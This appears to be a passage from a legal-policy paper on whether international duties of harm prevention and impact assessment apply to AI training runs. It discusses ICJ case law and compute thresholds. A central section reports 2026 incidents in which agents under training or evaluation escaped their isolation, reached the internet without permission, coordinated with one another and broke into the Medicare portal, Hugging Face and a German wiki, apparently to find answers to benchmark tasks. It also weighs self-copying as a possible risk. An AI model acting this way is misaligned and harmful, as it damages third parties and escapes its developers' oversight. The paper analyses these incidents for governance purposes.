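Where no list applies, a state has to examine the individual project. The International Court of Justice's *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), the judgment on the two San Juan River disputes, sets out the steps. Before a state begins an activity that could harm the environment of another state, it must determine whether there is a risk of significant transboundary harm. If there is, it must carry out an environmental impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, it must notify and consult the state at risk, where that is necessary to settle the preventive measures. In its earlier *Pulp Mills* judgment the Court referred to industrial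 activities, but in 2015 it held that the principle applies generally to activities that may have a significant adverse impact across a border. A state must therefore take the first step even if its project is of an unusual type.

Nicaragua began dredging the lower San Juan in October 2010 to make it easier to navigate. Costa Rica feared that the work would reduce the flow of the Colorado River, a branch that runs through its territory, and so damage a protected wetland. In 2006, Nicaragua had studied the programme's effects on its own environment and also concluded that the flow of the Colorado would not change significantly. Costa Rica objected that the study did not support this conclusion and had neglected the wetlands.

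The Court examined the whole case file, not just the 2006 study, before finding that the dredging carried no risk of significant harm. The file included reports and testimony from experts called by both countries, who had confirmed the study's conclusion about the flow. The International Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *Construction of a Road in Costa Rica along the San Juan River* (2015), also mentions the programme's limited scope. A modest preliminary study can therefore be enough if its conclusion holds up when other experts check it.

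Costa Rica started building its road along the same river in December 2010. Its lawyers told the Court that officials had made a preliminary assessment when they decided to build and had found no risk of significant harm. They argued that the works were modest, that the road was clearly not a highway and partly followed existing tracks, and that the river already carried a heavy load of sediment. The Court accepted that a preliminary assessment is one way a state can find out whether a risk exists, but Costa Rica produced no evidence that it had made one.

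The judges then assessed for themselves the risk the project had posed at the end of 2010, considering its nature, size and planned setting. The road was nearly 160 kilometres long and followed the river for 108 of them, and about half of that stretch was entirely new. Roughly half of the riverside stretch lay within 100 metres of the bank, and in places the road came within 5 metres of it. Builders would often have to work on slopes, and almost a quarter of the road would cross land that had been forest, which made erosion more likely. Hurricanes, tropical storms and earthquakes could make the erosion worse. There was a wetland of international importance on the Costa Rican side and another protected wetland in Nicaragua. From these features the Court concluded that the project carried a risk of significant transboundary harm.

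Costa Rica's other defences also failed. It claimed an emergency because of a military confrontation with Nicaragua, but the road would take years to finish, and the government had issued its emergency decree only after work had begun. It produced several environmental studies between 2012 and 2015, but they assessed the effects of stretches already built, and the duty requires a state to evaluate future risk before construction starts. Sediment from the road made up at most 2 per cent of the river's total load, but this did not help Costa Rica's case either.

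The case supports the Commission's view that an activity's context matters more than its type. The only roads on the original Espoo list were motorways and express roads, so a list of that kind would probably not have covered this road. The danger came from its length, its slopes, the cleared forest and the neighbouring wetlands, all specific to this project and its location.

The judgment also shows why a state that screens a training run and decides that no full assessment is necessary should write down its reasons and evidence before the run begins. If another state later challenges the decision, an oral assurance that officials considered the matter will carry little weight. A written finding does not bind a court, but it helps the state defend its decision. The Court did not decide whether a state that skips the screening breaches its duty if the activity turns out to carry no risk.

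### Do the Commission's reasons hold for AI training?

A list of AI activities written today would very probably be incomplete. Suppose a state listed only the training of very large general-purpose models. The list would cover Run B from the earlier examples, the large model with a small chance of helping someone start an epidemic. It could easily omit Run A, the model trained to find and exploit software flaws, because a specialised model need not be very large. It could also omit small models trained on biological data, and further training of an existing model, which may add a dangerous skill at a fraction of the original cost. The state could add entries for each of these, but the list would still cover only dangers that someone had already noticed.

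This objection is decisive against a closed list, which would free every unlisted activity from any duty. It is much weaker against a list that only determines which projects the authority looks at first. The Espoo Convention lets states treat an unlisted project as listed, and the Prevention Articles oblige a state to keep identifying risky activities whatever its list contains.

The International Law Commission's worry about changing technology applies to AI more than to almost any other industry. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act with an annex of high-risk uses, such as systems for selecting job applicants, but no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and legislators added a chapter on such models before the Act became law in 2024. They could correct the omission quickly only because they were still negotiating the proposal.

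The proposal that the International Law Commission rejected allowed for additions and deletions, and the Commission did not explain why these would not keep the list up to date. Espoo's 13-year wait for its revised Appendix I suggests that states may be slow to use a power to amend. A national regulator can act much faster if the law lets it change the list by regulation. The risk of an outdated list is therefore a strong objection to an annex to an international text, but only a moderate one to a list in national law.

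The Commission's point about application, context and manner of operation is harder to answer. Suppose two companies train models of the same size on similar data. One works on an isolated cluster, guards the parameters and plans to offer the model through a monitored service. The other gives its unfinished model open access to the internet and plans to publish the parameters. A list based on the type of model would treat the two runs alike, although the second poses a much greater risk to other countries.

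The analogy with roads and dams is limited, though, because the developer of a general-purpose model does not know what its users will do with it. An engineer who plans a dam knows the site and the purpose, so the state can examine most of the context beforehand. Before a training run, the state can ask about security, tools and the intended form of release, but much of the "application" does not exist yet. The state therefore has to rely more on the type and scale of the run than it would for a dam. A list still cannot be the whole method, for the reason the Commission gave, but its disadvantage is smaller when the alternatives also lack information.

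### Few, large and planned

Supporters of a list can reasonably reply that frontier training runs are much easier to identify than most hazardous activities. Only a small number of companies can afford them, the months of planning give a state time to ask about them, and the data centres need so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Finding every chemical store or riverside road on its territory is a far larger task for a state.

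The same facts allow a state to register runs individually, as governments license nuclear reactors one by one. Each developer would notify the authority of a planned run, and the authority would examine it in its own context. This avoids the Commission's objection about context, because it does not assume that all runs of one type are equally dangerous. In 2000 the Netherlands proposed a duty on companies to inform the state, and such a duty would supply the necessary information.

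But this reply shows only that a state could find out about the largest runs, not that those runs are risky. Costa Rica knew about its own road and still failed to assess it. The reply also holds only for runs at the frontier. Specialised models and further training of existing ones are cheaper and more numerous, and a developer may decide on them at short notice. A register also needs a rule about who must notify, and the obvious rule is a compute threshold. That amounts to a list with a single numerical entry, like the 25 tonnes for chlorine, but no one understands how computation relates to harm as well as toxicologists understand the effects of chlorine.

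For runs outside the register, a state could follow paragraph (9) of the commentary to Article 7 and choose general characteristics to look for. Size and hazardous materials roughly correspond to the scale of the run and the content of the training data. Distance from the border has no equivalent, because people in any country can use a model offered online. Better indicators would be training aimed at breaking into computer systems or designing biological agents, access to outside networks during training, a plan to publish the parameters, and dangerous results from the developer's previous model. An official could ask about all of these on a short form before training starts.

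The BBNJ Agreement suggests also asking the developer on the form whether it can say with reasonable confidence what the model will be able to do. If it cannot, that alone would justify screening. A state would need to word the question carefully, because researchers cannot fully explain how any large neural network produces its output. If "poorly understood" referred to the model's inner workings, every run would qualify, even Run C, the small translator of appliance manuals. The Agreement refers to the effects of the activity, which the developer of Run C can describe well enough.

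## Can a training run cause harm abroad before the model is released?

AI models can cause harm before they are released. In 2026, models that their developers were still training or testing broke into other organisations' computers, and one victim was a foreign government. A state that waits to examine the finished model before deciding about the risk may therefore act too late.

### The Australian health portal

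The clearest cross-border case is an intrusion into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The American company OpenAI had assigned an agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks by operating software) to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on papers tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data on 18 June (the morning of 19 June in Australia). The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

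OpenAI later told the responsible agency that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, deleted data or kept its access. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI said the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

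OpenAI has described the timing of the breaches in two ways. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that they happened while it was evaluating a model it had not released. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a blog post based on the Guardian's report, quotes an opening statement in which chief strategy officer Jason Kwon referred to "internal training and evaluation". On either account, a review at the point of release would have come too late to prevent the breaches.

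### The attack on Hugging Face

The history of the most damaging incident starts in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to reinforcement learning runs that the company began in May and June for research models it did not intend to release. OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of the training environments. The agents found ways to get online and to communicate with each other, and one had reached the internet by 26 May. An internal team noticed disallowed access in late May, but when the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who dealt with it did not understand how far the agents' isolation had already failed. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.

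One of these was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to obtain a hidden answer. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of these tasks. Agents that were stuck began to look for solutions on outside services, and between 10 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. One of the internal research models was mainly responsible. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model involved in the incident.

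Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no tampering with the models it offers the public. It had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and called in forensic specialists and informed the police. OpenAI later added that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. In its first statement on the incident, updated on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) also reported that the agents had used four accounts on four other services.

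The attack may still fall outside the Prevention Articles, because the developer and the main victim are both American. OpenAI mentions servers in four regions but does not name the countries. If some of those servers, or the owners of the private data, were in another country, part of the harm was transboundary. The most damaging incident therefore may not have caused harm abroad, and the one that clearly caused such harm did little damage.

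### Other incidents

Other developers had similar failures. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta models reached real organisations during evaluations. The evidence on Google is also thin. A Ukrainian news report, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, mentions that a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May.

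According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. OpenAI has also described incidents in which its models reached the public internet during evaluations by third parties, including the British government's AI Security Institute. If a model did harm in another country during one of the Institute's tests, Britain could itself be a State of origin, because the activity would have taken place on its territory and under its control.

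The table applies the legal questions to the main incidents. The sections after it explain the less obvious answers.

| Incident | Stage | Did it cross a border? | Was the harm significant? | Could an informed observer have foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal, 18 June | Evaluation, possibly training | Yes, into Australia | Probably not on its own | Arguably |
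| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July | Evaluation, after isolation failed in training | Uncertain | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's and Meta's models reach real organisations | Evaluation | Uncertain | Uncertain | In general terms |
| Google's model enters three companies' systems, May | Evaluation | Uncertain | Uncertain | In general terms |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki, reported in September | Uncertain | Apparently, into Germany | Uncertain | Yes, if it happened after May |

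### Was any of this harm "significant"?

If harm done through computers counts as a physical consequence, the Hugging Face attack qualifies, because a company lost control of part of its production systems, lost private data, and had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

The Medicare breach is harder to classify. The agent took statistics and file names from an old portal but did not damage it. Australia spent money on the response, including a task force and a forensic investigation, and these costs are measurable. But governments investigate almost any intrusion they discover. If the cost of investigating were enough to make harm significant, nearly all detectable harm would qualify, and the Commission meant to distinguish significant harm from detectable harm.

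The case is also harder to dismiss because its extent was at first underestimated. Marles said in September that the agent's contacts with three other Australian sites appeared normal, but Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had accessed data on at least five government sites, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations around the world. A state that treats a developer's testing programme as a single activity would have to add these intrusions together, and the total harm might be significant even if no single intrusion caused significant harm.

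The other fact is about probability. Article 2 concerns the risk an activity carries, so an intrusion that did little damage can still be evidence that a worse one is likely. Kwon told the hearing that the breaches were accidental and "not super sophisticated". An intrusion that takes little skill is easier to repeat, perhaps against a system that a hospital needs for its daily work. That would resemble Run A, the invented example in which a badly secured model damages foreign hospitals. The real incidents make the route to harm in that example more plausible, but not its 60 per cent probability or 20 million dollars of damage.

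### What could an informed observer have foreseen?

A properly informed observer needs to foresee the general danger, not the exact flaw that an agent will exploit. Before July, OpenAI had several facts that made the general danger of the Hugging Face attack visible. Developers had known for about a decade that models trained with rewards sometimes cheat to obtain them. The evaluation contained many tasks that no model had solved, and OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards on models that were good at breaking into software. In late May, its staff saw agents on the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments.

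OpenAI can reply that it had tested the isolated environment and that the agents exploited flaws nobody knew about. It also says that some early signals look clearer with hindsight. This is a fair warning, because the Commission's standard concerns what an observer could have known at the time of the activity. Hindsight matters less for the resumption of the tests on 8 July, because by then agents had reached the internet, obtained administrator access to an internal system and caused an outage. An observer who knew this would have expected another attempt.

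Whether the harm was foreseeable is a closer question in the Medicare case. By 18 June, OpenAI staff had seen agents break the limits set on them, but only inside the company's own infrastructure. The task pointed to Australia, so contact with Australian websites was to be expected, but a break-in was harder to foresee. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the break-in as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. For the evaluations at Anthropic, Meta and Google, an informed observer could have foreseen only the general danger that the barriers around a test sometimes fail.

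Since July, it is no longer credible to argue that nobody could have foreseen harm from a run of this type. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". The risk seems to have persisted after the first corrections. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI alerted New South Wales to another hack in the week before the October hearing. New monitoring allowed it to do so within 48 hours.

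If an American authority had asked OpenAI in June whether its agents had ever escaped their limits, managers might honestly have said no, because the team that had seen the signs in late May had not made them widely understood. A questionnaire at the planning stage would not have solved this, so the state would also need developers to report incidents during the run. OpenAI said after the German incident that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour in training, evaluation and deployment, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

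### Why the period before release can be riskier

A model can be more dangerous during testing than after release, because a developer that wants to know the most a model can do removes the safeguards that would hold it back. After the July attack, OpenAI measured how often one of its models tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the same model did the same tasks with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI designed this test itself after the attack, so the exact ratio deserves some caution, but the result fits the International Law Commission's view that risk depends on the manner of operation.

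The comparison is for a single use of the model. After release, the model is used millions of times, sometimes by people who intend harm, so the total risk may well be higher. A state has to consider the risk both before and after release.

Internal deployment comes between testing and release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks and used by a limited group of staff. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and the company suspended access until it had built new tests and monitoring. The episode suggests that a developer may not discover a danger until its own staff use the model for real work, with real files and connections, though it is not evidence of harm abroad. In a later statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI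 accepted that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

### What is only argued to be possible

These incidents involved stolen data, misused accounts and repair work. The more serious harms that people fear before release remain hypothetical.

Theft of an unreleased model's parameters is the most plausible of these routes. A thief who copied them could run the model without any safeguards, and the developer could not switch it off. The July incident shows part of this route. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster in OpenAI's own network. The company's account does not report any theft of parameters, and the company has since tightened control over them. For harm to follow, a thief would have to obtain the parameters, have enough chips to run the model, and use it against someone in another state.

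It is debatable whether the Prevention Articles cover harm that depends on someone else's crime. The Commission's general commentary refers to tracing the physical link between an activity and its effect, including "several intermediate links", which could include such harm. But its examples are mostly accidents, and a stranger's deliberate attack is less closely connected to the operator's own activity than a leaking tank is. A state could sensibly require strong security for a powerful unreleased model without settling this question. It would have a weaker case for classing a training run as risky only because someone might steal the model.

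A model might also copy itself to outside computers and keep operating there, or an employee might use it to help make a weapon. Observed behaviour is closer to self-copying than it was a year ago, since agents stored data and set up relays on outside services in July. There is less evidence for either possibility than there now is for unauthorised intrusion.

During most of pre-training, a model has almost no way to cause harm abroad unless someone steals it, because it does not yet operate any software. The risk rises when the model gets tools and a network connection during reinforcement learning, even if the developer believes it has closed that connection.

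### The comparison with solar geoengineering

International lawyers have already debated whether the duty of prevention limits the development of a technology or only its use, in the case of solar geoengineering. Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example with fine particles sprayed from aircraft into the upper atmosphere. It might also disturb rainfall in other countries, and stopping it suddenly would cause rapid warming. In *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, Sulyok (2025) distinguishes two parts of the customary duty, one concerned with repairing harm and the other with preventing it. She argues that the second part already binds states, although no court has yet found a breach of it without material harm.

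Sulyok's point holds for the duty to prevent harm, but a state can breach a procedural duty without proof of significant harm, as Costa Rica did when it failed to assess its riverside road. For training runs, the procedural duty is more useful because it obliges a state to assess a run before it starts.

The strictest reading Sulyok considers would require states to give up a technology that is incompatible with prevention. Hundreds of scholars have called for a global agreement not to use solar geoengineering. The European Commission's scientific advisers proposed a moratorium on deployment and on large outdoor experiments. Sulyok leaves open whether research demands the same care as deployment.

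The advisers' distinction between computer studies and outdoor experiments is helpful for AI. Modelling the climate on a computer hurts no one, while an outdoor experiment releases particles that may drift. Training a model in isolation is like the computer study, and training or testing it with a connection to outside systems is like the outdoor experiment. OpenAI thought its model was isolated when the July attack happened, so a state has to examine how good the isolation is and cannot rely on the developer's description.

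The case for banning geoengineering applies less well to training runs, because it rests on the view that large-scale use would inevitably harm some countries. A training run may or may not cause harm, and better isolation and monitoring can reduce the risk, so authorisation with conditions is usually more fitting. The argument for early action is stronger where the damage could not be undone, as with the theft of a model's parameters. Sulyok cites two dissenting judges in the *Pulp Mills* case, Bruno Simma and Awn Al-Khasawneh, who found preventive logic especially compelling for irreversible harm.

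### The latest moment for a decision

The Prevention Articles apply to both "planned" activities and those already under way. In its general commentary, the International Law Commission placed prevention in the phase before significant harm might occur. A model that will use tools during training might cause such harm before release, so the phase ends before then. OpenAI began its reinforcement learning runs in May at the earliest, and an agent had unauthorised internet access by 26 May, less than four weeks later. A notified state may take up to six months to reply.

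A law that required approval only before release would also not cover models that developers never intend to release, such as the OpenAI model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face.

The state has to make its first finding while the developer is still planning the run, and should expect to look again before the model first receives tools or a network connection. If the state waited until after pre-training and decided before reinforcement learning began, it could examine a checkpoint before the model had acted on anything. But the developer would have to leave an expensive cluster idle, or use it for something else, while other states considered their replies. There may also be no pause between the stages, because they overlap and many runs start from an existing model.

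The second look is needed because the Articles continue to apply while an activity is under way. In paragraph (15) of the commentary to Article 1, the Commission explained that they apply to activities as they are carried out from time to time. It gave the example of a safe reservoir, which comes under the Articles once an earthquake makes it dangerous. For a training run, the equivalent of the earthquake may be a test result, a new tool or the discovery that agents have reached the internet. On this reading, the late May observations at OpenAI could have brought a previously harmless run under the Articles, in which case the developer would have needed authorisation to continue, even if nobody had thought the run risky in April.

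Article 6 extends a state's authorisation requirement to activities that already exist when the state introduces it. A state that adopts a licensing law for training runs would therefore also have to examine the models that companies on its territory are already training, testing or using internally, including those they do not plan to sell.

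## Can computing power identify the risky runs before they start?

A state that examines a training run at the planning stage has no model to test, but it can ask the developer how much computation the run will use. Laws in Europe, the United States and South Korea use this measure. It is uncertain, however, whether larger runs are more dangerous.

### Two ways to count

Developers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are mostly multiplications and additions of decimal numbers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how it applies the EU's AI Act, allow developers to choose how they estimate the total. The annex describes the two usual methods.

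One method works from the design of the model. For a large transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, the total is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens used in training. To predict one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, so the total is 6 operations per parameter per token. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

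P has to be the number of active parameters, because many recent models use only some of their parameters to process each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations with the active parameters and 6.0 × 10^25 with all of them. Counting all of them would wrongly put the model above the EU's legal threshold of 10^25.

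The other method is the hardware calculation introduced earlier, which multiplies the number of chips, the length of the run, the top speed of one chip and the share of that speed the cluster achieves in practice. That share is well below 100 per cent because chips lose time waiting for data and for each other, and engineers have to restart the run after faults. If 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, run for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 35 per cent of top speed, they perform about 2.7 × 10^26 operations.

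An authority can use the hardware formula as a check even if it doesn't trust the developer's figures. Running at full speed without pause, 10,000 of these chips could perform at most 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, so a developer with no other chips could not reach 10^26 in that time. But the authority needs to know what numerical precision the chips will use. Many chips work about twice as fast with shorter, less precise numbers, and the European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. At double speed, the same cluster could reach 1.7 × 10^26.

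### What belongs in the total

Deciding which computations to include is harder than adding them up. As a general rule, the European Commission expects developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, later fine-tuning, and the generation of private synthetic training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

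Developers may leave out compute used to test the finished model, to run experiments that only informed the engineers, and for auxiliary models such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning. They may also leave out compute used to train a "parent" model whose outputs they use to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation.

The guidelines give no separate formula for reinforcement learning, but the reasoning about discarded samples should apply to the attempts a model makes during it. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts at tasks and learns from all of them. Generating them takes 2 operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10^24 in total, and learning from them takes 6, or 1.2 × 10^25. This raises the training total from 2.4 × 10^25 to 4.0 × 10^25, so a developer that reported only pre-training would understate the total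 by 40 per cent.

### Why the figure exists before the run

Developers plan the size of a run in advance, because a cluster of 100,000 chips costs billions of dollars. The EU's legislators relied on this in the AI Act, whose preamble explains that developers allocate compute in advance and so can know before training ends whether they will cross the compute threshold. The European Commission asks them to make the estimate earlier, before the large pre-training run begins.

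The EU accepts estimates that are, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent. For most runs, that is precise enough to tell whether they will exceed its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. A run estimated at 2.4 × 10^25 would still exceed it if the true figure were 30 per cent lower. Only estimates between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 leave the answer unclear.

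Developers can predict the compute for reinforcement learning least well, since they may decide how much to do only after seeing how the pre-trained model performs. An estimate from the planning stage may therefore be accurate for pre-training but too low for the whole run. The European Commission requires developers below the threshold to monitor their compute throughout the model's life and to notify it if the total will exceed the threshold. A state applying the Prevention Articles could instead ask for a compute ceiling and treat any plan to exceed it as a major change that needs new authorisation.

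According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing regimes rely on developers to report their own compute, and none has an independent technical means of checking that a figure is correct or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier AI rule in New York that largely failed because each company decided for itself whether the rule applied to it. They still consider compute easier to verify than most alternatives, because the companies that run data centres can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long.

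### The lines in force

Legislators have settled on two main figures, 10^25 and 10^26.

| Law | Line | Main duties above the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish safety information and report serious incidents, with further duties for companies earning over 500 million dollars a year | In force since January 2026 |
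| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and its decree | 10^26, with further conditions | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's life | In force since January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the federal government | Issued in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |

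California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, and covers developers that have started training and intend to pass 10^26. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California is putting SB 53 into practice, reports that Illinois has a similar framework. Treaty proposals vary far more than these laws. Those compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would prohibit runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27.

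Article 6 of the Prevention Articles would require developers to get permission before training, but none of the laws in the table does. The EU's procedure comes closest, because officials can learn of a run before it starts. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will meet it. The notice gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and describes how the provider calculated it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. The EU's amending law of July 2026 postponed many duties for high-risk systems but left those for general-purpose models on their original timetable, according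 to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Presumption, rebuttal and designation

In the EU, crossing the computing threshold creates a presumption that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore that it poses a systemic risk. The provider can try to rebut this presumption when it notifies officials. It bears the burden of proof and must supply what it knows about the model's capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. Its duties continue while officials consider the argument. If they accept it, the provider must notify them again if the facts change substantially.

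The European Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a ground for rebuttal. It regards a model with strong capabilities and good safeguards as a risky model whose provider is managing the risk. Under the Prevention Articles, safeguards could count in the developer's favour, because how an activity is carried out affects its risk.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a scientific panel alerts it. Bommasani and colleagues note that it may consider the number of parameters, data set size, training cost and energy use, benchmark results, and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. Several of these facts exist only after release, so designation mostly corrects omissions after a model is in use.

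Two features make the EU's threshold a poor guide to transboundary harm. The chapter covers only general-purpose models, so a model that can only play chess or predict the weather falls outside it however much compute it used. A powerful model that only designs proteins presumably does too. The definition also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI's internal research model, which did most of the damage to Hugging Face, was not meant for release. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites an analysis by the legal researcher Matteo Pistillo, who concludes that the Act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions. A company could still dispute whether its duties began while it was only testing the model.

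### How many models cross each line

By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 floating-point operations. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, had estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI marked the Claude Opus 4 estimate as speculative. Eight models had no numerical estimate, and some of those may also exceed 10^26.

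The counts are inexact. Twelve of the 25 models with a numerical estimate lie between 1.0 and 2.2 × 10^25, and Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models exceed the threshold. Where a developer published too little, Epoch AI inferred the model's compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models with known compute.

The numbers have grown since then. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold in the following months. Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that 103 to 306 models would be above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. A regulator with a fixed threshold would have to supervise all of them or raise the threshold.

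### Why legislators chose compute

Larger models trained on more data generally perform better across many tasks, which is the main reason for treating compute as a sign of risk. Epoch AI's estimates provide some evidence that compute and benchmark scores are related, because the researchers could infer one from the other to within a factor of about two. However, the inference worked only for models that were about equally efficient, and the researchers did not use it for models trained to reason at length before answering.

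Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the fullest defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute correlates with capability and risk, that regulators can express it as one number, that developers know it early, that outsiders can verify it, and that no other measure combines these advantages. They concede that it is an imperfect proxy for risk. They would use it as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look, not to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt.

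The argument for using compute is strongest at the planning stage. Bommasani and colleagues compare four kinds of threshold, based on the developer's size, the cost of training, the model's test results, and its effects in use. Test results are available only after a model exists, and effects only after people use it. The developer's size is known in advance but is a bad guide, since some companies with few employees build leading models while very large companies in other industries only experiment with AI. Training cost, which is most conveniently measured by compute, is the only one of the four that is both known beforehand and specific to the run.

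### The same ability for less compute

Better data, network designs and training methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development, collects estimates that this compute falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year.

These rates determine how quickly a compute threshold goes out of date. If the compute needed to train a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations will take 10^25 after 12 × ln 10 / ln r months. That is about 25 months if the factor is 3, 15 months if it is 6, and 7 months if it is 60.

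The EU's negotiators agreed on the threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023. If the computing power needed to match a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year, then by October 2026 a developer could match a typical 10^25 model from 2023 with about 4 × 10^23 operations. At a factor of 6, it would need only about 6 × 10^22, which is less than the 10^23 that the European Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Projecting the factor of 60 over so long a period would be unreasonable.

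DeepSeek-V3, for example, came close to OpenAI's GPT-4o on many benchmarks, according to its developer. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o, which was released seven months earlier, took 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, more than eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Part of that difference may be error, because Epoch AI inferred the GPT-4o figure from benchmark scores.

Researchers estimate efficiency from general measures, such as how accurately a model predicts text or how well it answers exam questions. This matters for the Prevention Articles because the compute needed to help someone make a pathogen or break into a hospital's network may fall faster or slower than the average.

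The largest runs are still worth watching as training becomes more efficient. Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that a better method makes existing abilities cheaper for everyone, but also lets the companies with the most chips reach new abilities first. If so, a new danger will usually appear in a very large run before it appears in cheaper ones. A state that examines the largest runs would then have some time to prepare, though at the faster rates of progress it might have less than a year.

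### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

When the US government chose a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, pre-training accounted for nearly all the compute in a frontier model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and test-time compute, the computing power used when a model runs, have since become more important. A threshold can include reinforcement learning, as California's and the EU's do, but this depends on developers counting it honestly.

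Total training compute does not always identify the more capable model. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, at 6.4 × 10^25 operations. GPT-5, released that August, was more capable, yet Epoch AI researchers later estimated that it had taken less compute to train. They explained that OpenAI could gain more by applying a great deal of reinforcement learning to a smaller model than by pre-training another very large one. They expected training compute to rise again in later models.

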